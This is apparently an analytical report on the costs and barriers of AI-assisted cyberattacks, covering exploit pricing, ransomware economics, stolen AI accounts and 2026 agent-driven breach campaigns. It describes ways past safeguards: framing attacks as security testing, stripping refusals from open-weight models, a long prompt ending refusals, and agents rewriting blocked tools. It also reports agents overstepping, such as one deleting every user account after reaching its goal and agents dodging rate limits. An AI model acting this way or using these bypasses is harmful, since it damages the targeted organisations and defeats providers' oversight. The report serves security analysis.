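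Suppose an attacker makes $2 from each victim and can reach 100,000 victims through a popular program or 1,000 through an obscure one. For simplicity, assume an exploit costs the same for either program.

| Cost of the exploit | Result, popular program | Result, obscure program |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $180,000 profit | $18,000 loss |
| $2,000 | $198,000 profit | breaks even |
| $200 | $199,800 profit | $1,800 profit |

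When the cost falls a hundredfold, profit from the popular program rises by only 11%, but the obscure one goes from a heavy loss to a profit. An attacker could then make $180,000 from a hundred obscure programs, as much as from the popular one at the old cost.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that "attacker scarcity" has protected small companies. A software company with 50 employees and poor defences has faced little risk from expert intruders because they had more valuable targets. Irregular expects cheaper attacks to end that protection, though it gives no cost figures. Smaller organisations do seem less able to stop ransomware attacks. The security company Sophos (2026) reports that 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped them before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000.

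Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them, at a total cost of $270. The researchers checked each report by hand and found that 19 were real, three of them serious. They concluded that such attacks did not yet pay, because even companies with millions of users offered an average reward of only $501 for this type of flaw.

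Token cost may not have been the main obstacle, though. Each serious flaw cost $90 to find, which an attacker could recover by making ten cents from each of 900 users. Checking 54 reports and writing the exploits by hand would probably have cost much more. Newer models can do some of that work, as Anthropic's and Heelan's experiments showed.

Models can also increase the profit per victim. In a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues, a model worked through a bank's website and transferred $500, using about $3 worth of tokens. The researchers relayed the model's commands by hand, and the bank would normally have asked for a second confirmation. Searching the emails of 150 Enron employees for blackmail material would have been a worse investment, costing several thousand dollars with the only model that did it reliably. The example they report is a single extramarital affair.

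### Programs that hold money

Smart contracts make it possible to measure both the cost of an attack and the money it yields. They are blockchain programs that automatically handle trades, loans and other payments. Their code is often public, and a flaw can let an attacker withdraw other people's money directly.

In a project supported by Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that people attacked between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together produced working exploits for 207 of them, worth $550.1 million in simulated thefts. That total doesn't show whether the attacks would have been profitable, because the researchers chose contracts they knew to be vulnerable.

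In October 2025, they had GPT-5 examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, once each. They ran this test in simulation too.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Total cost of the scan | $3,476 |
| Cost per contract scanned | $1.22 |
| Vulnerable contracts found | 2 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract | $1,738 |
| Takings per exploit | $1,847 |
| Profit per exploit | $109 |

The scan's profit is about 6% of its cost and depends on two flaws, one worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200. If the model had missed the more valuable one, the scan would have lost about $2,300. The same flaw could have brought in nearly $19,000 if the model had found it in June, when the most money was at stake.

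The calculation leaves out labour, and in the simulation the agent had a million units of the blockchain's currency to trade with, far more than most thieves have. Real attackers also have competition. Four days after the agent found the smaller flaw, somebody else used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning hacker rescued the money exposed by the other flaw.

Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens used per successful exploit fell by 70.2%, which they say gives an attacker about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money. That is true for someone who already knows which contracts are vulnerable. But in the scan, 2,847 of the 2,849 runs found nothing, so shortening only the successful runs would barely reduce the scan's cost.

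Skipping contracts that are unlikely to be vulnerable would save much more. If a cheap filter removed half the contracts but kept the two vulnerable ones, the cost per vulnerable contract would fall to about $870 and the profit per exploit would rise to nearly $980. The researchers expect attackers to filter contracts this way.

An attacker with a small budget is unlikely to find an exploitable flaw, even at $1.22 a contract. At the rate this scan found them, scanning 100 contracts for $122 would give about a 7% chance of finding at least one.

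### What a break-in can earn

A criminal who breaks into a company usually has to demand a ransom, either to unlock encrypted files or to keep stolen ones private, because most companies don't keep their money in a program that an attacker can exploit to withdraw it.

Estimates of the typical ransom payment vary because each source covers different victims. Coveware helps victims respond to attacks, and its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) gives a median of $150,000 for April to June 2026. The average was $1,880,612, largely because of a few very large payments. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), an official US analysis of reports from financial institutions, gives a similar median of $155,257 for 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports much lower medians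 from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, at $12,738 for 2024 and $59,556 for 2025.

Veeam, Coveware's parent company, reports in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that 19% of victims in Coveware's cases paid in the same quarter, the lowest share on record. At that rate, an attacker needs about 5.3 break-ins for each ransom. The table shows the resulting token cost per ransom if each successful break-in costs $100, $1,000 or $10,000 in tokens.

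| Tokens per break-in | Tokens per ransom paid | Share of a $150,000 ransom | Share of a $59,556 ransom | Share of a $32,500 ransom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | about $530 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| $1,000 | about $5,300 | 3.5% | 8.8% | 16% |
| $10,000 | about $53,000 | 35% | 88% | 162% |

The $32,500 in the last column is FinCEN's median for incidents involving Phobos, the lowest among the ten types of ransomware it reports on most often. If tokens cost $10,000 per break-in, attackers who rely on ransoms of about $32,500 would lose money. At $1,000, tokens are an ordinary business expense for most gangs, and at $100 they hardly matter. The earlier estimate of $1,400 per success on AISI's simulated network is close to the $1,000 in the middle row.

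The 19% payment rate comes from Coveware's own cases, which Veeam says are not a representative sample. In a survey by Sophos, 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom. At that rate, tokens at $10,000 a break-in would cost about $21,000 per ransom paid, or 64% of the $32,500. The calculation also assumes that a network a model can break into would yield a typical ransom, but easy targets may have less money.

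Attackers also have cheaper ways to break in. In Coveware's cases that quarter, they mostly tricked employees or used stolen login details, and exploiting software flaws became less common. Some attackers walked into law firms pretending to be IT staff. A gang that can get a password with a phone call has little reason to spend $1,000 on tokens, unless the model lets it attack many more companies.

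### What an exploit can sell for

Some attackers may prefer to sell an exploit rather than use it. Prices are usually secret, but a US criminal case revealed some. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* cites court papers that put the price at about $240,000 for the first exploit, $500,000 for a later one and $2 million for another.

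A token bill of $10,000 is about 4% of the lowest of those prices. But these tools came from a company that supplied the US government and its allies, and nobody has shown that a model can produce anything comparable for $10,000. The Linux exploits that cost Anthropic up to $2,000 each worked only for an attacker who already had access to the machine.

The broker also paid in stages. Under the $500,000 contract, Williams was to get $300,000 first and two later payments of $100,000 each. The broker generally made the first payment only after confirming that the code worked, and the later ones if it kept working. A seller whose exploit stopped working after a software update could therefore receive much less than the advertised price.

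At the low end of the market, the average reward of $501 that Carlini and colleagues cite wouldn't cover $1,000 in tokens. Prices could also fall if models made exploits easier to produce, so future sellers may earn less than today's prices.

### Whom a high price could stop

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, divides attackers into three classes. The first is leading cyber powers such as the United States, China and Russia, which he thinks have had abilities like those of Mythos Preview for some time, at a higher cost. The second is advanced criminal groups, mainly Russian-speaking. The third is everyone else, including countries without dedicated hacking units and criminals without the necessary resources. He expects the third class to benefit most from the new models.

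The token prices discussed here can't stop a leading cyber power, but they could limit how many targets it searches, which is why IAPS considers computing power a strategic advantage. Even a smaller country could easily afford $10,000, so a lack of skilled people or access to a good model is more likely to hold it back.

Organised criminals can also afford to start making attacks. FinCEN links $13.3 million in payments over three years to Phobos, although its typical ransom was small. For groups like these, which attacks are worth making depends on the price. Lewis says they prefer easy targets with high returns, and he expects cheaper attacks to widen the range. He worries most about banks, which are better protected than most other targets.

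Price matters more for individuals and small groups, because they have to buy the tokens before any ransom arrives. Suppose each break-in costs $1,400 and 19% of victims pay. Five break-ins would cost $7,000, with a 35% chance that nobody pays. For a 95% chance of at least one ransom, the attacker would need about 15 break-ins, costing $21,000. With a typical ransom of $150,000, the expected return is far higher than the cost, but someone with $2,000 and no backer would probably run out of money before a victim paid.

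However, individuals and small groups already extort companies, and they accounted for 17% of the cases in Veeam's report, up from 13% the previous quarter. Veeam does not say that these attackers used AI to break in, and most may have needed very little money. Lewis's third class also includes people who lack skill, and cheaper tokens help them only if the model can supply that skill.

### When somebody else pays

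Attackers may not have to pay for their own tokens, although the comparisons so far assume that they do. A customer's software usually identifies itself to an AI provider with a key, which works like a long password, and the provider bills the customer for everything done with that key. An attacker who steals the key can use the provider's models at the customer's expense.

In January 2025, Microsoft made public a lawsuit against people it accused of using stolen customer keys to access its paid AI service and selling that access. The case was about making harmful images, but attackers could also use a stolen key for hacking at the customer's expense.

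Criminals already trade in stolen login details of many kinds. Coveware describes a continuing supply from malware that collects passwords and from brokers who sell access. In June 2026, attackers used a stolen credential to get into the systems of Klue, a market intelligence company, and collected more digital keys. Those keys opened customer records, not AI accounts, but attackers could look for both in the same break-in. Even restricted models may be exposed. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an article for the think tank CSIS, mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos Preview but doesn't say how people got in or what they did with it.

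Flat-rate subscriptions can also shift part of the cost to the provider. If a $200 monthly plan lets a user make ten runs that would each cost $85 at normal prices, the user gets $850 worth of tokens for $200. Usage limits and rules against hacking restrict how much of the cost an attacker can shift this way.

An attacker with an open-weight model could run it on somebody else's hardware. Criminals already control large numbers of hijacked household devices, such as routers and cameras, but these have far too little memory to run a large model. A company server with suitable chips would be much more useful. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could run an open-weight model inside the victim's own network, where monitoring of outside traffic would not reveal the attacker's scanning.

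People who expect cost to limit attacks can reply that somebody still has to supply the computing. Ten thousand runs at $85 each would cost $850,000, whoever paid. A stolen account with a spending limit of $5,000 a month would cover 58 runs a month. If each run took about ten hours, as Bowley reports for Opus 4.6, an account that allowed one run at a time would take more than eleven years to finish them all.

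Stolen access isn't free to the thief either. If buying or stealing it costs a fixed amount, then

attacker's cost per finished run = cost of getting access ÷ runs finished before it is cut off

A stolen key that costs $100 and lasts for 20 runs costs the attacker $5 a run. If the owner notices the bill and cancels the key after one run, that run has cost $100, more than the $85 the attacker would have paid for normal access. If the owner cancels it halfway through a ten-hour run, all the work done so far could be lost. The theft also gives investigators another crime to trace, and whoever sold the key may be an informer or a cheat.

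Heavy use of a stolen account is easier to notice and quickly reaches the account's limits. Free or stolen access is therefore most useful to attackers with only a few targets, and a price of several hundred dollars would otherwise have been most likely to deter those same attackers.

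## The barriers that are not about money

A third view in this dispute is that price was never what stopped people from breaking into companies. Anyone who can raise a few hundred dollars, or steal an account, can pay for an attack on a weakly protected network, yet very few people with that much money have ever broken into a company. They may not know how to direct a model, they may be unable to get a good enough one, or defenders may catch them. Some dangerous work also requires hands-on skill, which tokens can't buy. One way to test this view is to give people free use of a model and see whether they still fail.

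### Whether a beginner can direct a model

RAND, an American research institute, ran such a test for the British government. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people with different levels of skill, held between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Everyone attempted challenges that included three complete attack chains.

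Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but most of the trial's differences were too small to rule out chance. The models helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which suggests they were better at helping beginners start than finish. RAND supplied the models, so the price of tokens can't explain the failures.

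The result didn't hold for long. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, while participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

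The second study used newer models and an agent that could run commands itself, whereas in the first a person had to type the commands the model suggested. RAND didn't test these two changes separately. Its own researchers also operated the agent, so the second study doesn't directly show that a novice would get as far. Sperisen and colleagues infer that a novice would from how simple the prompts were, but they concede that some non-technical people may find installing Claude Code daunting.

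They also saw one model save time and money by building on what another model had already done to the same system. If that happened in the runs they counted, the $20 is too low, but even $60 would be a small sum. The people in the first study had free models and mostly failed, so the barrier for these challenges was skill, and an agent removed most of that barrier.

Professionals who use the strongest models are less sure that skill no longer matters. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, the security company Palo Alto Networks reports finding 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, when it usually finds 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, though this rate fell once the company adapted the models to the systems they were searching. The network equipment maker Cisco wrote that the models are wrong often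 enough to make "unreviewed output worthless".

Lee Klarich, Palo Alto's chief product officer, replied that attackers won't have the same trouble because they already know how attacks work. That is true of professional criminals but not of beginners. Beginners may still get some help from the task itself, because an agent trying to break into a website finds out whether a flaw is real by using it, while a company has to check every reported bug before it changes its software.

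Expertise still helps when the task gives less feedback or the software is unusual. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) looked at how teams used an AI assistant in a hacking contest. Under time pressure, many teams handed over entire tasks, and whether that helped depended strongly on how much they knew, partly because experts wrote more detailed prompts. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie expect Mythos Preview to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and industrial control systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

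According to Anthropic, the least skilled people who misused its models used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. A beginner with a model can therefore use nearly as many techniques as an expert. These counts don't measure success, though, because someone can try 16 techniques without breaking into any system.

### Getting hold of a good enough model

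Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. Providers use refusals, identity checks and monitoring to protect models that anyone can buy. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. The refusals wasted their time but didn't necessarily stop them.

Stricter controls shut some users out. In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) tested how discreetly AI agents hack, and had to drop Claude Opus 5 because it refused every time. When they used GPT-5.6 Sol through a reseller, a filter intermittently blocked their prompt, and the agent did nothing in 50 of 70 runs. With a key from OpenAI's programme for trusted security users, they got 69 usable runs. They needed no such key for the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

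Monitoring works more slowly. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* describes a September 2025 campaign that Anthropic blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got Claude Code to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic closed their accounts and warned the targets, but the group had already broken into a few.

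No provider checks who uses an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 or monitors what they do with it. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but people have removed the refusals from such models for a few thousand dollars. Once one group of attackers has done this, it can share the modified model with others.

Refusals can also hinder defenders. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that when an autonomous agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company asked a closed model for help. The model refused, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

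The remaining protection is restricted models' lead over other models. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* covers a test of 18 models by the consultancy Booz Allen. Claude Mythos scored 80, the next model 49 and Kimi K3 38. Only Mythos could break in without a stolen password and then take control of the whole network. But Booz Allen also paired Claude Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th, with cheap attack software, and according to the headline this erased the ranking. If so, restricting the best model protects less than one would expect from the scores.

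Stolen accounts weaken identity checks too. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that underground shops now resell stolen access to models. In some thefts, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst they reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. One network of hijacked machines made millions of calls to models in about 24 hours before the owner cancelled the stolen credentials. These charges far exceed the $5,000 monthly limit assumed in the earlier stolen-account example, so some thieves can get enough computing for very large campaigns. Buyers avoid the identity check but still have to get past the model's refusals.

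### Why money cannot buy unlimited retries

On AISI's cyber ranges, the agent starts inside a network that nobody defends, and it isn't penalized for setting off alerts. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts therefore measure how often it reaches the goal when nobody is trying to stop it. RAND wants tests with active defenders, but warns that they are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

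Defenders also change what repeated attempts are worth, because they may respond to a failed one by fixing the flaw, changing the stolen password or disconnecting the machine. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of closing the route for good. A failure that leaves the route open puts the attacker back at the start, so the chance of ever getting in, even with unlimited money, is

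p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

The table applies this to Mythos Preview's 30% success rate on the range and to the 1.7% in Irregular's cryptography challenge.

| Chance that a failure closes the route | Chance of ever getting in, at 30% per attempt | Chance of ever getting in, at 1.7% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 63% |
| 10% | 81% | 15% |
| 50% | 46% | 3% |

With no defenders, an attacker who succeeds on 1.7% of attempts spends $224 on average to get in. If one failure in ten closes the route, the same attacker has an 85% chance of never getting in, whatever the budget. A more capable model would improve those odds, but cheaper tokens wouldn't.

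This matters much less in what Irregular calls a wide-net attack, in which any target will do. When one route closes, the attacker moves on to the next target, and if the odds of success there are the same, the expected cost per success stays at $224. Defenders have to pick out real threats among failed attacks and ordinary traffic, and watching everything can cost more than attacking. An attacker after one guarded target can't move on, and a state that gets caught can also face legal and political consequences.

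### What it costs to go unnoticed

In StealthBench, Dawson and Wood tried to estimate how much it costs for an agent to work discreetly. They built 14 small web applications based on mistakes they had seen agents make in real security tests, such as copying a stolen key into a file that the target could read. An agent could solve each task either discreetly or recklessly. Three AI models then read the record of every run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had given itself away.

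Across 771 runs of eight models, agents solved the task 68% of the time, but solved it without a mistake of this kind only 44% of the time. The table gives costs for six of the models.

| Model | Cost per solve | Cost per undetected solve |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $0.31 | $0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.32 | $0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.53 | $0.87 |
| Trinity Large | $0.76 | $0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.72 | $1.08 |
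| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.12 | $2.05 |

On these averages, going unnoticed costs less than twice as much, so the added cost would deter few attackers. But results varied widely between tasks. On three of the 14, more than 90% of runs were both successful and clean, while on four others no model produced a clean solve. One of those four required the agent to register an outside address with the application. Agents solved it in 38 of 54 runs, but every time they used something the target could trace. The expected cost of an undetected solve is therefore undefined for that task, and paying for more of the same runs may never produce one.

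The agents often carried on after they had what they needed. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol got the secret text by changing an administrator's account, and then deleted all five user accounts. Another model solved the same task by creating a single throwaway account. When an application limited how fast they could send requests, agents tended to look for a way around it, which is behaviour that security software checks for.

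"Undetected" overstates the result, since there were no live defenders or detection software. All three judges were also among the models tested, although they didn't know which model had produced which run. Nobody told the agents to be discreet, so an attacker who did might get better results. But Dawson and Wood say that agents in their real tests had made such mistakes even when told not to. Some of the mistakes might also not matter to a thief who already has the data and may not mind leaving a mess.

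### Work that needs hands

Outside hacking, cheap access to a model can help very little. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a biology laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those who couldn't. If the two groups were about the same size, these percentages correspond to four and five people.

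The trial had too few successes to rule out a modest effect, but it does make a large improvement unlikely. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. Asking a chatbot for advice costs little, and nearly everyone failed anyway, so something other than cost must have been the limit. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge for an untrained person in this kind of work.

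The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory result with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Most of RAND's participants, who had chatbots from the same period, also failed. In hacking, the next step was to let an agent type the commands. A model that can only advise someone at a laboratory bench can't take over the work in the same way, although newer models may give better advice.

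### What gave way in autumn 2026

Anthropic estimated that Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the work in the September 2025 campaign. People still made several high-level decisions, and only a few of about 30 attempted intrusions succeeded.

A year later, one hacker's instructions to AI agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 websites from 25 September and broke into over 100, including those of the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who had been watching, put the token bill at roughly $5,000, or $50 per break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this is an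 estimate, not a confirmed bill.

Unlike the $50 figure for the OpenBSD flaw, this one includes the failed attempts. It works out at about $4 a site, and one site in twelve was breached, so someone with $200 could expect four break-ins at that rate. The hacker seems to have used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, so the controls on a closed model didn't prevent the campaign either.

The biggest change from RAND's trial is how little the attacker had to know or do. Price also mattered, because the campaign was so broad. At $85 each, the cost of a full-length Opus run on AISI's range, 1,200 attempts would have cost $102,000, more than most people working alone could afford.

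Other reports describe the same change. In November, Google said it had for the first time seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved. According to Help Net Security, the attackers' system compared popular web applications before and after a security fix, identified the flaw that had been fixed, and wrote and launched an exploit. That month, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that runs attacks with AI agents. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the bureau as saying that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once.

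Most of these attacks were on easy targets. Google says the methods haven't changed and that attackers still rely on stolen passwords and outdated software. It isn't clear how much the Chinese-speaking hacker gained. Deere found no sign that anyone had seen sensitive information, and the home appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents had reached only a separate site with product support pages.

Stealth has improved much less. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the tools leave noisy traces even when they succeed. Those traces help only if somebody acts on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that spent more than two weeks attacking a telecoms company and 13 organisations that used its data centre. The agent changed its approach after security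 software blocked one exploit, and wrote a replacement for a tool that the software blocked. It ran on DeepSeek Flash, and a long prompt was enough to stop the model from refusing. Malbear Labs, the security company that found the attack, doesn't say whether it confirmed the agent's claims with any victim.

Attacks on more important targets have also succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. The general success rate is probably lower, since victims are more likely to notice and report attacks that worked.

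The cases that researchers discovered have a different bias, toward careless attackers. NorForge found the website campaign because the hacker had left the control software open to the internet. Google's evidence came from an exposed server, and Malbear's from an unprotected folder. A more careful group using the same agents might not have appeared in any of these reports.

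## How far published cost figures can be trusted for judging spread

Anyone judging who will soon be able to afford an attack has to start from a published price. Most published prices are wrong for that purpose, but they can still be useful if the reader knows whether they are too high or too low. Aldasoro and colleagues priced a network attack at more than ten times what a run probably cost and still found it affordable, so a lower price only strengthens their conclusion. A price that is too low can't show that an attack is affordable. Almost anyone has $50, but that paid for only one of the roughly one thousand runs in the search that found the OpenBSD flaw, so it doesn't follow that almost anyone could have found it.

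### How the token limit changes the price

Evaluators have to stop unsuccessful runs at some token limit. The limit they choose affects both the average cost of a run and the success rate, and so the expected cost per success. AISI expects this cost to fall and then rise as the limit increases. With a very low limit, hardly any runs succeed, so each success is expensive. A higher limit lets more runs succeed, but eventually most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has made a fatal mistake, is following a useless idea or faces a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult challenges.

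AISI's hypothetical model shows how large the effect can be. It succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose that no run succeeds in the first million tokens and that each doubling of the token limit then adds 5 successes per 100 runs, which roughly matches AISI's two percentages. Suppose also that tokens cost $1 per million and that a run ends when it succeeds or reaches the limit.

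| Token limit | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0% | $1.00 | undefined |
| 1.5 million | 2.9% | $1.49 | $51 |
| 2 million | 5.0% | $1.97 | $39 |
| 3 million | 7.9% | $2.91 | $37 |
| 10 million | 16.6% | $8.99 | $54 |
| 50 million | 28.2% | $39.42 | $140 |

For the same model and task, an evaluator who stopped runs at 50 million tokens would report nearly four times the cost found by one who stopped at 3 million. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million would conclude that the model couldn't do the task. The highest limit best shows what the model can do, but an attacker who can retry freely would do better to give up at 3 million tokens and start again.

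That advice fails for tasks that always take longer, because a short limit would stop every run before it succeeded. For example, models solved some AISI tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. AISI therefore suggests drawing the curve for each model on the tasks of interest.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured how a spending cap affects results on Cybench, a public set of 39 hacking challenges, which each model attempted three times. They capped spending at $2.10 per attempt and then calculated the results for a cap of $0.80. The higher cap raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 76.1% to 86.4% but made each success about 40% more expensive. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 18.8 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 2.6, since GPT-5.5 had usually finished before spending $0.80.

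*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget brought one model almost no extra successes on Cybench. Most of the tasks that the tested models could solve came from an easier set of challenges, and nearly all of the models' successes came within 2.5 million tokens.

### A price that needs recalculating

Kassianik and colleagues explain their costs more fully than most. They counted the model's tokens and, in a separate test where agents investigated attacks, the agents' paid lookups, which ranged from half a cent for a web search to $1.29 for a domain's ownership history. They left out the computers that ran the tests, the software for searching logs, storage, and the time an analyst would need to review the results.

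Even so, their prices per solved challenge are probably three times too high. They divided the total bill by the number of challenges solved in an average pass through the set, but the bill seems to cover all three passes. The bill for Opus 4.8 was $94.58, while a single pass through 39 challenges, capped at $2.10 each, should have cost no more than about $82.

| Model | Success rate | Published cost per success | Cost if the bill covers three passes |
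|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $0.42 | $0.14 |

The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, but the ranking is itself misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol looks cheapest because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts at almost no cost and solved the other 11, which may have been unusually easy. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2% of the challenges. A price measured through one account may therefore be a poor guide to what someone with a different level of access would pay.

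### Two AISI prices that don't match

AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 on its simulated network at about $85, or $0.85 per million tokens. The same model cost $15.17 per task on short tasks that it always solved, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

If the $15.17 covers all five attempts and each used its full allowance, the price was $1.21 per million tokens. If it covers one attempt, the price was at least $6.07 per million. Either way, tokens cost more on the short tasks than on the long run, and the difference would be larger if any attempt finished early.

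AISI doesn't explain the difference, give token counts for the short tasks, or say whether "per task" means one attempt or five. Shorter sessions resend less earlier text, so a smaller share of their tokens would qualify for the cheaper cached rate. That could account for $1.21, but $6.07 is more than Anthropic charges for uncached input on this model, so it would require little or no caching or an unusually large amount of output.

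The five-attempt reading also fits AISI's earlier tests better, where runs cost about $10 on average with a limit 20 times as high. If it is right, each success on a short task cost about $3, not $15. A third possibility is that the prices come from a separate set of tests, mentioned in a footnote, with a limit of 50 million tokens. GLM-5.2 was still 2.5 times cheaper, as long as AISI counted both models' attempts in the same way.

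### What the bill leaves out, and what inflates it

A poor set-up can make an attack look far more expensive than it needs to be. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten real programs and asked them to find an input that would crash each one. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with different software around it.

| Agent software | Tasks solved out of 10 | Total cost | Cost per success |
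|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench's agent | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that the two expensive agents cut old text from the history too crudely, so the model had to repeat work and the cache saved less. They ran each combination only once and did not isolate the cause. Still, an evaluator who chose the worst of the three agents would have overstated the cost of a success more than elevenfold.

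Leaving out part of the system, by contrast, makes the cost look too low. In one of their tests, a helper program used a second model to suggest where the flaw might be. The main model's bill fell by 39%, but the total bill rose by 15% once they added the second model's tokens.

Their costs also leave out choosing which part of a program to attack, writing the code that feeds it test inputs, and running the server that checks for crashes. At $125 an hour, the bottom of the range Bowley used, one hour of an expert's time on this would cost about 145 times the $0.86 in tokens.

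How much expert work adds to the cost of an attack depends on how often attackers can reuse it. If building an attack tool takes $10,000 of expert time, the first break-in is expensive, but over 10,000 attacks the tool costs $1 per attack. Someone who downloads it for free pays nothing for it. But checking results adds a cost to every attack, unless the agent can tell by itself that it has broken in.

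Headline prices can make a model look more or less expensive to use than it is. eesel AI's *Claude Mythos 5.1 pricing* points out that Anthropic cut the price of cached input from 10% to 2.5% of the ordinary input price, which lowers an agent's bill even if the headline price stays the same. Claude Fable 5.2's headline price is 20% below its predecessor's, but CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending, reports that the model's cost per task at maximum effort roughly doubled in independent tests.

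### The main figures compared

The last column below compares each price with what one success would cost an attacker in similar conditions.

| Source | Date | Price | Measured or calculated | What it covers | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | undated | $224 and $965 | measured | all runs on two test challenges | too high if attackers stop bad runs sooner |
| Xiao and colleagues | October 2025 | $1,738 | measured | a scan of 2,849 smart contracts that found two flaws | too low, leaves out labour |
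| Carlini and colleagues | April 2026 | under $50 | measured | the run that found the OpenBSD flaw | far too low |
| Carlini and colleagues | April 2026 | under $20,000 | measured | about 1,000 runs with several dozen findings | too high if other findings are useful |
| Breunig | April 2026 | $12,500 | calculated | one attempt at a simulated network | too high |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | July 2026 | $5,000 to $10,000 | calculated | one attack on a network | too high |
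| AISI | July 2026 | about $85 | measured | one full-length Opus run on a simulated network | too low, the runs never reached the goal |
| AISI | July 2026 | $15.17 | measured | short tasks that Opus 4.6 always solved | five times too high if it covers five attempts |
| Kassianik and colleagues | July 2026 | $1.16 | measured | GPT-5.5 on 39 challenges | probably three times too high |
| Xint | September 2026 | $4.24 | measured | one run that found a flaw in Chrome | too low if it leaves out failures |
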